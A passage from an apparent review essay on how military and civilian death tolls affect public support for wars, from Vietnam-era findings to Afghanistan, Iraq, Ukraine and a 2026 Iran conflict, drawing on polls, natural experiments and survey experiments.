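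Opinion changed less in the autumn. In late August, Navigator Research found 54% opposed to the military action, the highest share in its series. In a Pew survey that ended on October 4, 65% disapproved of Trump's handling of the action and 33% approved (Hartig, *Iran Conflict Remains Deeply Unpopular*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken after the November midterm elections, 71% of respondents and 51% of Republicans said they would support a law to end the war (DeCamp, *Poll*, 2026).

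Yet the Reagan Foundation's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), from the same days, found the public divided over the military action and a majority in favour of expanding limited operations. Approval of the action had fallen in that survey too. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since someone can want Congress to end a war and still support operations described as "limited".

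People can oppose a war because of losses they expect, so early American opposition to the Iran war doesn't prove that costs were irrelevant. In a CNN poll from the war's first two days, 56% thought a long conflict was likely. Others had different complaints, including rising petrol prices and the lack of a vote in Congress. Someone who had feared thousands of American deaths would have been relieved by a toll of 13.

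## Natural experiments with the timing and place of deaths

The day a soldier dies and the town the soldier came from are largely matters of chance, so natural experiments can separate the effect of deaths on support from the effects of other events in a war better than poll trends can. Some compare interviews from before and after a death, and others compare places that lost many soldiers with places that lost few.

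### Interviews before and after a death

Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Losing on the Home Front*, used Pew surveys of 26,776 people in nine countries with troops in Afghanistan: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Australia. Between 2007 and 2011, Pew asked whether the United States and NATO should keep troops in Afghanistan "until the situation has stabilized" or remove them "as soon as possible". The team matched each interview with the number of soldiers from the respondent's country killed in combat over the previous seven days. They compared people only with others from the same country and year, so lasting differences between countries could not produce the result.

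On average, 54% wanted the troops out. Each combat death in the past week raised that share by 0.8 percentage points, so three deaths would raise it by about 2.4 points. The ranges in the table are approximate and come from the published standard errors.

| Deaths counted | Change in share wanting withdrawal, per death | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Own country, combat, past seven days | +0.8 points | 0.2 to 1.4 |
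| Own country, combat, past day only | +1.6 points | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Own country, combat, two to seven days ago | +0.6 points | 0.0 to 1.2 |
| Own country, outside combat, past seven days | −0.6 points | −2.2 to 1.0 |
| Allied countries, combat, past seven days | +0.2 points | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| Own country, combat, seven days after the interview | 0.0 points | −0.4 to 0.4 |

The last row of the table checks whether people interviewed after a death were otherwise like those interviewed before it. Deaths in the week after an interview didn't predict the answers, as they probably would have if Pew had happened to reach war-weary people during periods with more deaths. The check can't rule out that other bad news that comes with a death, such as a failed operation, influenced the answers.

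The effect must fade with time, shrink as deaths accumulate, or both. More than 2,000 Americans died in the war, and at 0.8 points each they would have added more than 1,600 points to a share that can't go above 100%. The table shows some fading within a single week. The effect also appears to have shrunk, from 1.1 points per death before 2010 to an estimate slightly below zero in 2010 and 2011, after the United States had announced a surge of extra troops. Fetzer and colleagues suggest that people had got used to losses, or that a single death stood out less during a large escalation. Each further death also counts for less in Mueller's curve.

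The evidence also comes mostly from two of the nine countries. Of the 120 combat deaths that fell within the interview periods, 81 were American, 21 were British, and none were Australian or Spanish. For the United States and Britain together, the estimate is 0.6 points per death, with a margin of error that includes zero. The estimate for the other countries is about twice as large, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

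Deaths outside combat might have shown whether people react to the loss itself or to what it suggests about the war, because a fatal vehicle accident doesn't suggest that the enemy is winning. The team found no effect of such deaths and took this as support for the idea that combat deaths matter partly as a sign of failure. But the estimate is too imprecise to settle this, since its range includes the 0.8 points found for combat deaths. Newspapers also didn't cover Afghanistan more after accidents, so many people may not have heard about them.

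### When a sports final crowded out the war

Combat deaths did increase coverage. In 12 newspapers from the same countries, each death in the past week raised the number of articles mentioning Afghanistan or Kabul by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much coverage normally varies. Individual articles contained no more negative words than usual. The increase is compatible with what Althaus and colleagues found about mentions of deaths in the *New York Times*, because a death can lead editors to run more stories about a war even if those stories include little about the dead.

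To test whether coverage caused the change in opinion, Fetzer and colleagues needed events that pushed the war out of the news without affecting the war itself. They used the dates of football finals for the European countries, ice hockey finals for Canada, and late basketball playoff rounds for the United States. These matches were between clubs, so they should not have stirred up national feeling as a World Cup might.

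| | Ordinary days | Day of a match or the day after |
|---|---|---|
| Extra newspaper coverage over two days, per combat death | +0.14 standard deviations | +0.05 |
| Extra demand for withdrawal, per combat death | +0.7 points | −0.4 points |

Neither figure for match days is distinguishable from zero. Deaths seem to have changed people's minds only when news outlets had room to cover them. If so, a government that keeps deaths off the front page protects support for its war, at least for a few days.

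This finding rests on a small sample. Only 810 respondents answered around a match and within a week of a combat death, 771 of them Americans on 11 days and 39 Britons on two. The difference in opinion between match days and ordinary days meets only the looser 10% standard of statistical significance in the main analysis, though it stood out when the researchers randomly shuffled the match dates 500 times. A big match may also change who is free to answer the phone, or what is on their minds.

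### Deaths close to home

Researchers can also compare places, because the national death toll on any given day is the same for everyone, but only some states have just lost a soldier. Andrew Hayes and Teresa Myers, communication researchers, used 21 Pew surveys about Iraq from October 2003 to January 2007, with more than 30,000 respondents, and counted recent deaths from each respondent's home state. According to Ohio State University's *Deaths To Local Soldiers Matter In Shaping War Opinion* (2009), such deaths raised support for withdrawing troops "as soon as possible" by 1 to 4 points. The effect was largest within two to three weeks, whereas studies of Vietnam had generally looked at periods of 120 days.

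Althaus, Bramlett and Gimpel (2012), in *When War Hits Home*, also studied Iraq and likewise found that local deaths reduced support more than national ones and that the effect faded quickly. They argue that this counts against the cost-benefit account of war support. The death of a soldier from a distant state is as great a loss to the country as the death of one from nearby, and the loss is no smaller a month later. Someone keeping a running total of the war's costs should therefore weigh both deaths equally and continue to count them.

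Because these effects fade within a few weeks, they don't add up over a long war, though Hayes suggested they might. A steady flow of local deaths would lower support by a roughly constant amount, and support would recover when the deaths stopped. Support for the Iraq war stayed low after monthly deaths fell, so something more lasting than the reaction to recent deaths must have kept it down.

The two studies reached conflicting conclusions about who responds. Hayes and Myers found that local deaths had more effect on people who paid more attention to the news, while Althaus, Bramlett and Gimpel found that people who followed national and local news closely responded least. Either result is plausible. People who follow the news are more likely to hear about a death, but they already know more about the war, so they learn less from each death. Which effect is stronger may depend on how each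 team measured attention, but the conflict remains unresolved.

Comparisons between places assume that states with many deaths weren't already turning against the war for other reasons. They also can't measure a death's effect on the country as a whole. If the 1,000th American death in Iraq lowered support equally in all 50 states, a comparison between states would show no effect. So even if a study of this kind finds that local deaths affect support, national deaths may affect it too.

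### The 2004 election

*The Electoral Cost of War* (Karol and Miguel, 2007) compared casualties in Iraq with the change in George W. Bush's share of the presidential vote between 2000 and 2004, for each state and Washington, D.C. The data included about 1,100 deaths and 8,500 wounded. Each additional casualty per 100,000 residents was associated with a loss of 0.6 percentage points for Bush. The average state had 3.39 casualties per 100,000, so the average loss was about 2 points. On these estimates, Bush would have won 52.6% of the national vote without the casualties, instead of 50.8%, and carried four more states.

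That calculation assumes that the war had no nationwide effect on the vote. It may well have had one, in either direction. For example, the war could have won Bush votes everywhere by keeping terrorism on people's minds. Karol and Miguel acknowledge that they can't rule out a net benefit to Bush.

Their best check used casualties from after the election, which could not have influenced it. If some states had both high casualties and a drift away from Bush for unrelated reasons, later casualties should also predict the change in his vote, but they didn't. However, the check rests on only 51 observations, and the difference between the estimates for earlier and later casualties just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Leaving out Vermont and Hawaii, the two most influential states, reduces the estimated loss from 0.6 to 0.4 points per casualty.

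The size of the effect suggests that news reports mattered more than personal ties. A loss of 1.8 points is around two million votes, or roughly 200 for each person killed or wounded, and few soldiers have that many close friends and relatives who would switch their votes. Newspapers in a soldier's home state published an average of 15 articles about each death, almost half of them in papers outside the soldier's own media market (the area served by the same local television stations). This may be why Karol and Miguel found an effect for deaths across a state but none for deaths in a voter's own county or media market. If local grief and talk had caused the effect, it should have been strongest close to the soldier's home. The state result could instead reflect some other difference between states.

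Deaths early in the war reduced Bush's vote about as much as deaths shortly before the election, with no detectable difference between them. This result also conflicts with the survey research. If reactions fade within weeks, deaths from the spring of 2003 should have made no difference by November 2004. A death may affect what people tell pollsters only briefly but affect what they think of the president for longer. Or 51 observations may be too few to detect any fading.

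Musgrave's *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share* reviews two studies of the 2006 congressional elections that did find effects in smaller areas. In the Senate races, Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen found that Republican incumbents lost about 2 points in counties with unusually many deaths (two standard deviations more than in otherwise similar counties). In the House races, Christian Grose and Bruce Oppenheimer found that every two deaths in a Republican-held district were associated with an extra one-point swing to the Democrats. Deaths in Democratic-held districts had no such effect, so voters seem to have blamed the president's party rather than their own representative. Musgrave calls even the largest effects in this literature "distressingly small," enough to tip a close presidential race but not to remove a leader for incompetence.

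### Local deaths and members of Congress

Local deaths may also influence voters through politicians. Kriner and Shen analysed 7,500 congressional speeches about Iraq, according to Boston University's *Professor Kriner Publishes on Congressional Attitudes About War* (2014). In *Responding to War on Capitol Hill* (2014), they argue that members' responses to total casualties vary by party, but that all members respond to casualties among their own constituents. Kriner (2014) adds that members can make a war policy more politically damaging for a president by criticising it publicly, even when Congress can't pass a law to change it.

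Politicians can also respond to local deaths, which makes every comparison between places harder to interpret. Suppose that a soldier from Ohio dies, an Ohio senator criticises the war, and Ohioans then turn against it. They may be responding to the death or to the senator. The second explanation is Berinsky's, that events change opinion through political leaders. In Afghanistan, deaths affected opinion within a day, which left politicians less time to react, though still some. Karol and Miguel's results also offer little support for this explanation, since casualties had no larger effect in states where the presidential campaigns were most intense.

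### The death and the number

A local death adds only one to the national toll, so it gives people almost no information about the total. It also brings grief, pictures and conversation. Hayes pointed out that local reporters describe a dead soldier's school, friends and family, and he thought this emotional coverage probably explained why local deaths had such an effect. Karol and Miguel thought it more likely that people who see many local reports come to believe that the national toll is high. In that case, local deaths would have their effect by changing people's beliefs about the toll, but Karol and Miguel had no data on what voters believed.

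Kriner and Shen tested the emotional explanation in an experiment about the war in Afghanistan, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters. They recruited 849 people online and gave each person one of four news stories about a soldier's death. Two stories had a national style, with details of the battle and strategy, and two had a local style, with details of the soldier's life. The table shows the share of participants who then said they opposed the war.

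| Style of story | Soldier from the reader's state | Soldier not identified as from the reader's state |
|---|---|---|
| National | 62% | 53% (no state given) |
| Local | 62% | 50% (a different state) |

The soldier's home state made a difference of about 10 points, while the personal details made none. These results are hard to reconcile with Hayes's explanation, at least for written stories, which can't reproduce a funeral on the local news or a neighbour's distress. The number of deaths doesn't easily explain them either, because every reader learned of exactly one. A connection to the person who died changed people's answers, but the experiment didn't measure the effect of hearing about a death, because it had no comparison group that read nothing about one.

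Fetzer and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of a number by itself, in a 2020 survey experiment with 1,029 Americans. Everyone read that the war in Afghanistan was now the longest in modern American history. One group also read how many American troops had been killed in action, and another read how many troops from NATO allies had been. Respondents then chose between sending more troops, keeping the same number, reducing the number and withdrawing completely, and the team scored their answers from 1 to 4.

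The American toll moved the average answer towards withdrawal by 0.13 points on that scale, or 0.20 after adjusting for respondents' state, age, education and other characteristics. The larger figure is a fifth of one step on a four-step scale, a much more modest change than the paper's description of people becoming up to 20% more likely to support withdrawal. Only the adjusted estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard. The allied toll had a smaller effect that could be zero, and the difference between the two tolls' effects could also be due to chance.

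Telling respondents the number of American deaths, without names, photographs or home towns, may have shifted opinion slightly in the war's nineteenth year. That is a larger effect than the fading responses to individual deaths would suggest. But the experiment did not establish what respondents had previously believed about the toll. Some may have learned that it was higher than they thought, while others may just have had American deaths in mind when they answered.

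## Experiments with hypothetical wars

Fetzer and colleagues could not tell what their respondents already believed about American deaths in Afghanistan. Researchers avoid this problem by asking about a hypothetical war, where answers mostly reflect how much weight people give to losses.

### From scenario to answer

In *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*, Johns and Davies (2019) ran four experiments in early 2010, two in both the United States and Britain and two in Britain only. They surveyed 2,072 Americans and 2,628 Britons, and surveyed 2,140 of the Britons again a month later.

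In one scenario from 2010, respondents read that Iran was, according to their own government, close to being able to launch a nuclear strike, and that their government was considering air strikes on the Bushehr nuclear facility. The strikes would probably kill civilians because the facility was in a populated area. The scenario's expert, Professor Anna Knott, estimated that the strikes would kill 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 civilians and slow Iran's weapons programme by one year or ten. Each respondent saw randomly assigned numbers and a randomly assigned description of the victims, such as "civilian casualties" or "ordinary Iranians dying".

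Respondents then rated their support for the strikes from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly support). Americans who read about 50,000 deaths and a one-year delay gave ratings about half a point lower, on average, than those who read about 50 deaths and a ten-year delay. The death toll accounted for 0.36 points of that difference and the shorter delay for 0.17. In Britain the difference was about 0.8 points, of which the toll accounted for 0.52.

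In a story about a hypothetical war, the death toll is one detail among many. Some earlier researchers put it in the question itself, which gives respondents a strong hint. Johns and Davies describe an experiment in which Gelpi and colleagues asked some people whether they would approve of a military action "if it resulted in 2,000 civilian deaths". Approval was 17 points lower than among people asked the question without that clause. Some of that difference probably came from people with no firm view, who relied on the one consideration included in the question.

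### Recent losses and their trend

An experimenter can also show people patterns of losses that no single war would provide. *The Multiple Effects of Casualties on Public Support for War* (Gartner 2008) reports six experiments with almost 3,000 people. Three were about the Iraq war, two of them with nationally representative samples, and three were about invented interventions. Gartner theorizes that people use recent losses and the trend in losses to update their expectations of what a war will cost and how it will end. UC Davis' *War Casualties and the Presidential Election* explains that people's reaction to a month of heavy losses depends on whether the months before it were better or worse.

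Suppose that two wars each killed 100 soldiers last month. In the three months before that, the first war killed 20, 40 and 60, and the second killed 200, 150 and 120. On Mueller's curve, the second war should have less support because its total is higher, at 570 deaths compared with 220. On Gartner's theory, the first should have less support because its monthly losses are rising while the second war's are falling.

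The results supported Gartner's theory. Recent losses, the trend in losses and the combination of the two were all related to approval. If people respond this way outside experiments, a running total omits the information that would influence them most. A government could then truthfully publish a high total alongside a falling trend and lose little support.

Iraq does not fit the theory well, though, because support did not recover when monthly American deaths fell in 2007 and 2008. Respondents in an experiment about a hypothetical intervention have not had four years to form an opinion of it, as Americans had with Iraq, so a change in the casualty trend may affect them more than it affects the public during a long war.

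### Civilian deaths from one's own side's attacks

Johns and Davies found lower average support wherever the death toll was higher. The table shows the change in support on the 0–6 scale. The last two rows are calculated from the average change per step across ten possible tolls.

| Scenario | Deaths compared | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes on an invented country | 100 civilians, against no mention of deaths | −0.16 | −0.06 |
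| Air strikes on an invented country | 3,000 civilians, against no mention of deaths | −0.27 | −0.22 |
| Air strikes on Iran | 500 civilians, against 50 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Air strikes on Iran | 5,000 civilians, against 50 | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| Air strikes on Iran | 50,000 civilians, against 50 | −0.36 | −0.52 |
| British troops sent to an invented country | 5,000 civilians, against 5 | – | about −0.45 |
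| British troops sent to an invented country | 5,000 British troops, against 5 | – | about −0.8 |

These effects are small for such large differences in deaths. The first 100 deaths made no detectable difference to support in Britain and only a weakly significant one in the United States. In the Iran scenario, a thousandfold increase in the toll lowered American support by 6% of the length of the scale. Americans were 0.39 points more willing to bomb the invented country if it was mainly Islamic than if it was mainly Christian, a bigger difference than 3,000 deaths made. But the death toll reduced support by about the same amount whatever the victims' religion.

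The effects are fairly consistent in size when expressed, like Mueller's, per tenfold rise in deaths. A tenfold rise in civilian deaths lowers support by about 0.12 points among Americans and 0.17 among Britons in the Iran scenario, and by 0.15 in the scenario with British troops. The same rise in British troop deaths lowers it by about 0.27. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, a shift of 0.27 would move roughly 6% of people across the middle of the scale. In Bahador and Walker's curve for Iraq, support falls by 17 percentage points for each tenfold rise in American deaths. The comparison is rough because the countries and kinds of question differ. Still, either much of the fall in support for the Iraq war had other causes, or reading a number in a paragraph affects people less than years of real deaths do.

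The evidence that people care more about their own soldiers than about foreign civilians is weaker than one might expect. In the British experiment, the difference was statistically significant only at the looser 10% level, and there was no difference at tolls of 5 or 10. Johns and Davies also describe two experiments in which James Friedrich and Tiffany Dood asked small groups of American students how many deaths they would accept. Students asked about civilians did not accept significantly more deaths than those asked about American troops.

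People seem to weigh American deaths against foreign civilian deaths when a scenario makes them choose. In an experiment described by OpenGlobalRights, a human rights website, the United States could destroy a Taliban chemical weapons laboratory with an artillery strike that would kill 200 Afghan civilians, or send troops from house to house and kill no civilians. Support for the artillery strike fell as the number of American deaths it would prevent dropped from 50 to 5.

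### Names, faces and photographs

In Johns and Davies's Iran scenario, some British respondents read that the strikes would kill innocent people, "many of them women and children", while others read the phrase "civilian casualties". Support was 0.06 points lower in the first group, a difference well within the margin of error. The result surprised Johns and Davies, who, like many campaigners, had expected people to respond more to a victim's story than to a statistic.

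They then tried a stronger treatment, showing 1,910 Britons a newspaper report of a British air strike in the Middle East that had killed 10 or 100 civilians. The report told the story of one victim, who was a 35-year-old man, a 35-year-old woman or a two-year-old boy. Some versions included a photograph of the victim, either healthy before the strike or lying injured after it. Respondents rated how justifiable the strike was and how uncomfortable it made them feel.

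The higher toll lowered ratings of justifiability by 0.33 points but had no clear effect on discomfort. People who read about the woman were 0.26 points more uncomfortable than those who read about the man, but they thought the strike about equally justifiable. The photographs made no difference to justifiability, but people who saw a picture of the victim healthy were slightly less uncomfortable than people who saw no picture.

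So the personal details changed how people felt but not what they thought of the strike. Similarly, in Kriner and Shen's experiment, details of a dead soldier's life did not increase opposition to the war in Afghanistan. Neither experiment tested weeks of coverage, and Johns and Davies accept that other photographs might have had more effect. Every version of Johns and Davies's report included a victim's story, so they could compare different victims but not a story with a number alone.

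### Whether the deaths were intended

A death count also leaves out how the deaths came about. In a Cornell dissertation summarised in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, Stephen Roblin tested whether this affects support for using force in six survey experiments, two with nationally representative samples. Respondents read about civilian deaths that were accidental, foreseeable or intentional. Support was highest when the deaths were accidental, lower when they were foreseeable and lowest when they were intentional.

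Roblin argues that people judge their own military by ordinary moral intuition, much as they would judge anyone who harms a bystander, and don't need to know the laws of war to do so. If so, an investigation showing that commanders expected civilians to die could reduce support even if the published death toll stays the same. Accurate information could also help a government if it shows that deaths thought to be deliberate were accidents.

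However, *A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger, 2026) cites earlier work by Janina Dill, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino that found no difference between Americans' views of an attack aimed at civilians and one that killed civilians as a side effect. The evidence is also mixed on whether people excuse civilian deaths when a strike is effective. Roblin found that people still cared about civilians when a strike was effective, but that effectiveness changed how strongly they reacted. Johns and Davies found that people objected to a high toll about as much whether the strikes would delay Iran's programme by ten years or by one.

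In the newest of these experiments, civilian deaths had a much larger effect. Dill and colleagues asked 3,360 Americans about a possible American intervention in Esor, an invented country whose government threatened an ethnic minority, the Braam, with ethnic cleansing. Each person saw five pairs of strategies, which differed in their chance of success, in how many of the Braam consented, and in the number of civilian deaths among the Braam and among the country's majority. Respondents chose one strategy from each pair and rated both from 1 to 5.

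| Change in the strategy | Effect on the chance that people chose it | Effect on its rating, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 deaths among the Braam, against none | −24 points | −11% |
| About 2,000 deaths among the majority, against none | −22 points | −10% |
| 95% chance of success, against 50% | +19 points | +8% |
| Almost all the Braam consent, against almost none | +19 points | +12% |

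In Johns and Davies' first experiment, 3,000 deaths lowered ratings by only about 4% of the scale. Differences in design probably explain some of the gap between this result and Dill and colleagues'. Respondents who compare strategies side by side have little information besides the numbers, and they see every number change from one pair to the next. Dill and colleagues also compared 2,000 deaths with none, whereas Johns and Davies' respondents may have assumed that bombs would kill someone even when the text didn't mention deaths.

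The effects look larger in the choices than in the ratings because a small preference is enough to decide a choice. A drop of 24 points means that Americans would more often prefer an alternative that killed no one, which governments seldom offer the public. It doesn't mean that a quarter of Americans would turn against an intervention on learning that it would kill 2,000 people.

### Civilian deaths in an allied country

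In all these scenarios, the respondent's own country causes the deaths or sends the soldiers who die. The effect can reverse when someone else causes the deaths. *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement* (Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin, 2024) reports three experiments about the war in Ukraine and one about hypothetical wars.

In the first Ukraine experiment, half of about 1,200 Americans read in an illustrated article that the war had killed or injured more than 100,000 Ukrainian civilians, many of them in Russian attacks on homes, schools and hospitals. The rest read that the situation was complicated and uncertain. Respondents then answered six questions about American support for Ukraine on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had read about the civilians were 0.24 points more supportive. In a second experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 800, the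 difference was 0.18 points. In a third, also with 800 people, those who read about civilian casualties were 0.22 points more supportive than those who read about the same number of Ukrainian military casualties.

The effects are about as large as those Johns and Davies found, but in the opposite direction. The news increased support for military involvement as well as for humanitarian aid. Among Republicans, it had the most effect on support for sharing intelligence and sending weapons, and among Democrats, on support for sending troops.

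In one experiment, 300 people each saw ten pairs of hypothetical wars, all between an American ally and an American adversary, and said which ally in each pair should get more support. An ally with 100,000 civilian casualties was about 40 percentage points more likely to be chosen than an ally with none. Civilian casualties that the ally caused in the adversary country had no detectable effect.

Americans do seem to care about civilians on the other side. Deaths among Esor's ethnic majority, who weren't American allies, reduced support nearly as much as deaths among the people America was trying to rescue. American forces would have caused the deaths in Esor, whereas in the invented wars an ally would have caused them and respondents were choosing whom to help. People may see deaths as a reason to oppose a war when their own country causes them, and as a reason to act when their country might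 prevent them. An accurate casualty figure can therefore increase support for taking part in a war as well as reduce it. Johns and Davies mention an earlier hint of this in a study by William Boettcher, in which American students were slightly more willing to intervene in a humanitarian crisis when it threatened more civilians.

Kraitzman and colleagues attribute the increase to empathy. In their second experiment, people who read about the civilians felt more empathy for Ukrainians, and people with more empathy were more supportive of aid. They estimate that the added empathy alone would raise support by 0.32 points, but support rose by only 0.18. Some other reaction, such as a sense that the war was going badly, may have lowered support, but the gap is small enough to be chance. The researchers also measured empathy after support, so people who had just endorsed aid may have reported more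 empathy to be consistent with that answer.

Experiments on real figures ask people to guess the toll and then correct them. The Ukraine experiment didn't ask for a guess, and the toll in its passage was uncertain. Kraitzman and colleagues note that the United Nations human rights office thinks the true toll could be considerably higher than official reports, and that Ukraine's leading war crimes prosecutor has said it could be more than ten times the official count. Half the text was also about Russian conduct, so some readers may have become more supportive because Russia had attacked hospitals, regardless of the number of victims. That would fit Roblin's findings on intent.

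### What people infer from the losses

The main criticism of these experiments is that respondents fill in what the text leaves out. Someone who reads that a war will kill 50 people may picture a short, well-planned operation against a weak enemy, while someone who reads that it will kill 50,000 may picture a long war with no clear end. The researcher meant to change only the death toll, but the two respondents are judging different wars. Such an experiment lacks what methodologists call information equivalence, which requires that the versions of a text differ in readers' minds only in the feature the researcher is testing.

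Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that people were more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops, apparently because drones put no soldiers at risk. But leaders may use drones where ground troops would be in special danger. A reader who learns that an attack will use drones could therefore infer something about the enemy or the mission, and that inference could account for some of the extra support. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) later tested how much such inferences matter.

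In three new experiments, McDonald and Walsh led readers to believe that the weather, a factor unrelated to the conflict, had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. Support was then no different for the two kinds of attack. FORRT's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as a failed replication. That label is slightly misleading, because McDonald and Walsh changed the scenario to test an explanation for the original result.

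The finding is a serious problem for any claim that people support a war more just because it is safer for their own soldiers. It is less of a problem for experiments that state a death toll, because the drone experiments varied the weapon and left people to work out what it meant for soldiers' lives, which some may never have considered. It is also less of a problem for scenarios that state the war's prospects as well as its losses. In the Iran scenario, respondents knew how long the strikes would delay the weapons programme, so they had less reason to treat a high toll as a sign of failure, and the toll still lowered support. But they could have inferred from it that the planners were careless or that Iran would retaliate.

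How much these inferences matter depends on the purpose of the experiment. If researchers want to know whether people object to deaths in themselves, inferences about the rest of the war bias the result. If they want to predict what happens when the public learns a real toll, some of the inferences belong in the prediction, because newspaper readers make them too. Fetzer and colleagues thought that combat deaths in Afghanistan affected support for the war partly because people took them as a sign of failure. But during a real war, people have other evidence of how it is going, so they have less need to infer it from the death toll. An experiment with a hypothetical war will therefore probably overstate the effect of learning a real toll.

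### A war without parties

Invented wars also have no politicians arguing over them. Dill and colleagues chose a fictional country to avoid the partisan associations of a real one. That makes the results cleaner, but it removes what Berinsky considers the main influence on wartime opinion. No president has staked a reputation on intervening in Esor, no opposition leader has called the intervention a disaster, and respondents have no earlier position to defend. The same limit applies to scenarios about other costs, such as taxes or conscription.

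In the Iran scenario, one expert estimates the number of civilian deaths and nobody disputes the figure. The public rarely gets a single, undisputed figure in a real war. Johns and Davies analysed coverage of Iraq in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* from 2003 to 2011. The papers mentioned civilian deaths less often than military deaths, but the gap was never huge and had reversed by the final year. The bigger difference was that reports of civilian deaths often gave no number, or gave a disputed one. Johns and Davies therefore describe their results as the potential for civilian deaths to reduce support, and make no claim about how much they reduce it in any actual war.

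The effect in a real war can be much smaller than in an experiment, as a bombing in the 1991 Gulf War shows. American aircraft hit a bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad and killed several hundred civilians, many of them children. In one poll, 92% of Americans had heard about it. The United States said that the bunker was also an Iraqi command centre, and polls found no drop in the strong support for the war.

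## Experiments that give people the real figures

If people take their views of a war from politicians, as Adam Berinsky argues, telling them the true death toll should barely change their support. Berinsky tested this in 2004 with the Iraq War Casualty Survey. He asked Americans to guess how many of their soldiers had died in Iraq, then told some of them the true number before asking their opinion of the war. The people he told supported the war about as much as the others.

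Boettcher and Cobb (2006), in *Echoes of Vietnam?*, cite Berinsky's finding that few Americans could state the toll accurately, and add that only slightly more came within 20% of it. The real figures could therefore correct many people's guesses.

Berinsky may have found no effect because of the opinion he chose to measure. In the comments on a post on the polling blog Mystery Pollster (2005), he asked Christopher Gelpi why Gelpi's team studied casualty tolerance (the highest number of deaths at which people say they would still support an operation) rather than war support. Gelpi replied that "support" can mix two judgements, whether it was right to start the war and whether to carry on with it. A death toll is more relevant to the second. Someone who thought in 2003 that Saddam Hussein had to go may see no reason to change that view on learning that 900 soldiers have died rather than 600.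 Fetzer and colleagues, who found a small effect of the American toll in Afghanistan, asked about troop levels and withdrawal.

### News of a battle in Iraq

William Boettcher and Michael Cobb, political scientists at North Carolina State University, also found that opinions on withdrawal shifted. The students in their experiment read a mock *New York Times* article about an invented battle near Karbala, with losses that were realistic for Iraq at the time. The experiment falls between those that use a hypothetical war and those that correct people's beliefs, because the students already had opinions about the war but nobody corrected their beliefs about its total losses.

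In August 2005, 126 students read either that a battle had killed 25 Americans or that it had killed 25 Americans and 125 insurgents. In the first group, 38% called the battle a success, compared with 65% in the second. No group read about the battle without any deaths, so the experiment can't show how much the American losses alone lowered the ratings.

An experiment with 383 students in February 2005 had such a baseline, a group that read no article. The others read that 5 or 25 Americans had died, and some versions also reported five times as many enemy deaths. All the students then answered questions about the war as a whole. The table shows the estimated change in the share giving each answer, in percentage points.

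| Answer | News of American deaths only | News of American and enemy deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Students who had not backed Bush in 2004** | | |
| Progress in Iraq is very unsuccessful | +19 | 0 |
| Withdraw the troops | +25 | −7 |
| American casualties so far are unacceptable | −2 | −3 |
| **Students who had backed Bush in 2004** | | |
| Progress in Iraq is very successful | −1 | +14 |
| Keep the troops in Iraq | +4 | +6 |
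| American casualties so far are acceptable | −20 | +10 |

Only three of these changes are statistically significant: the 19-point change and, by the looser 10% standard, the 25-point and 14-point changes. The 20-point fall among Bush's supporters is not, which shows how little an experiment with some 120 to 140 people on each side can establish. Still, the significant results have a pattern. Figures for American deaths alone hardened opposition among students who were already likely to be critical of the war, and figures for enemy deaths strengthened support among students who were likely to favour it.

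American officers had reached a similar view through experience. The Pentagon had avoided enemy body counts since Vietnam, and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said in 2003 that "we don't do body counts on other people". In the spring of 2004, officers in Iraq began releasing them anyway. David Lapan, a Marine spokesman, argued that without the enemy number the public would have little idea whether an operation had succeeded. Boettcher and Cobb conclude that the tactic works, though they doubt that the counts were accurate and note that experts don't consider them a good measure of success. A reliable figure for American deaths could therefore reduce support less if it came with a doubtful figure for enemy deaths.

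In a later experiment, published in 2009, Boettcher and Cobb tested what they called an investment frame, the argument that the country must finish the war so that its soldiers will not have died in vain. The argument persuaded people who thought the invasion had been right. But people who had opposed the invasion were less willing to accept further casualties and spending after reading it than opponents who had not read it. A speech that presents past deaths as a reason to continue may therefore leave average support unchanged while widening the gap between the two sides.

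### The surge graph

Accurate information can also be unwelcome to a war's opponents. In 2007 President Bush sent more troops to Iraq and changed their tactics, a policy known as the surge. Insurgent attacks then fell steeply, but many opponents of the war did not recognize this. In a Gallup poll from February 2008, 70% of Republicans but only 21% of Democrats thought the surge was improving the situation, and 31% of Democrats thought it was making things worse.

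*The roles of information deficits and identity threat* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2017) describes an experiment from October 2008 with 1,000 Americans. Half saw a graph of the fall in attacks on American and allied forces, and half read a summary of the surge that left out its effects. Everyone then said how the number of attacks had changed, on a five-point scale from "decreased substantially" to "increased substantially".

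The graph made people's beliefs more accurate, even among supporters of withdrawal, who had the most reason to resist it. On the statistical model's scale of error, supporters started 1.26 units further from the truth than opponents. The graph moved supporters 0.61 units closer to the truth and opponents 0.44 units closer, though the effect on opponents could be due to chance. After both groups had seen the graph, they would have been only slightly closer together, still more than a unit apart.

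Half the respondents, also chosen at random, first wrote about a time when a value they cared about had made them feel good about themselves. The exercise contained no facts about Iraq, but among supporters of withdrawal who had not seen the graph, those who did the exercise answered more accurately. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that some people half know an unwelcome fact but find it uncomfortable to admit, so some of the wrong answers may not have come from ignorance. However, the exercise did not make people more receptive to the graph.

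The experiment measured beliefs about attacks, not support for the war. It is evidence against the idea that people simply refuse to accept awkward facts about a war, but someone could accept that attacks had fallen and still want to leave Iraq, or even see the fall as a sign that the troops could now go home.

### The wars since 2022

Correction experiments on the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran are scarce. The closest are the Ukraine experiments by Kraitzman and colleagues, which gave respondents a figure of more than 100,000 civilian casualties. The researchers don't know what respondents believed beforehand, so they can't say whether respondents learned something new or were only reminded of something they already knew.

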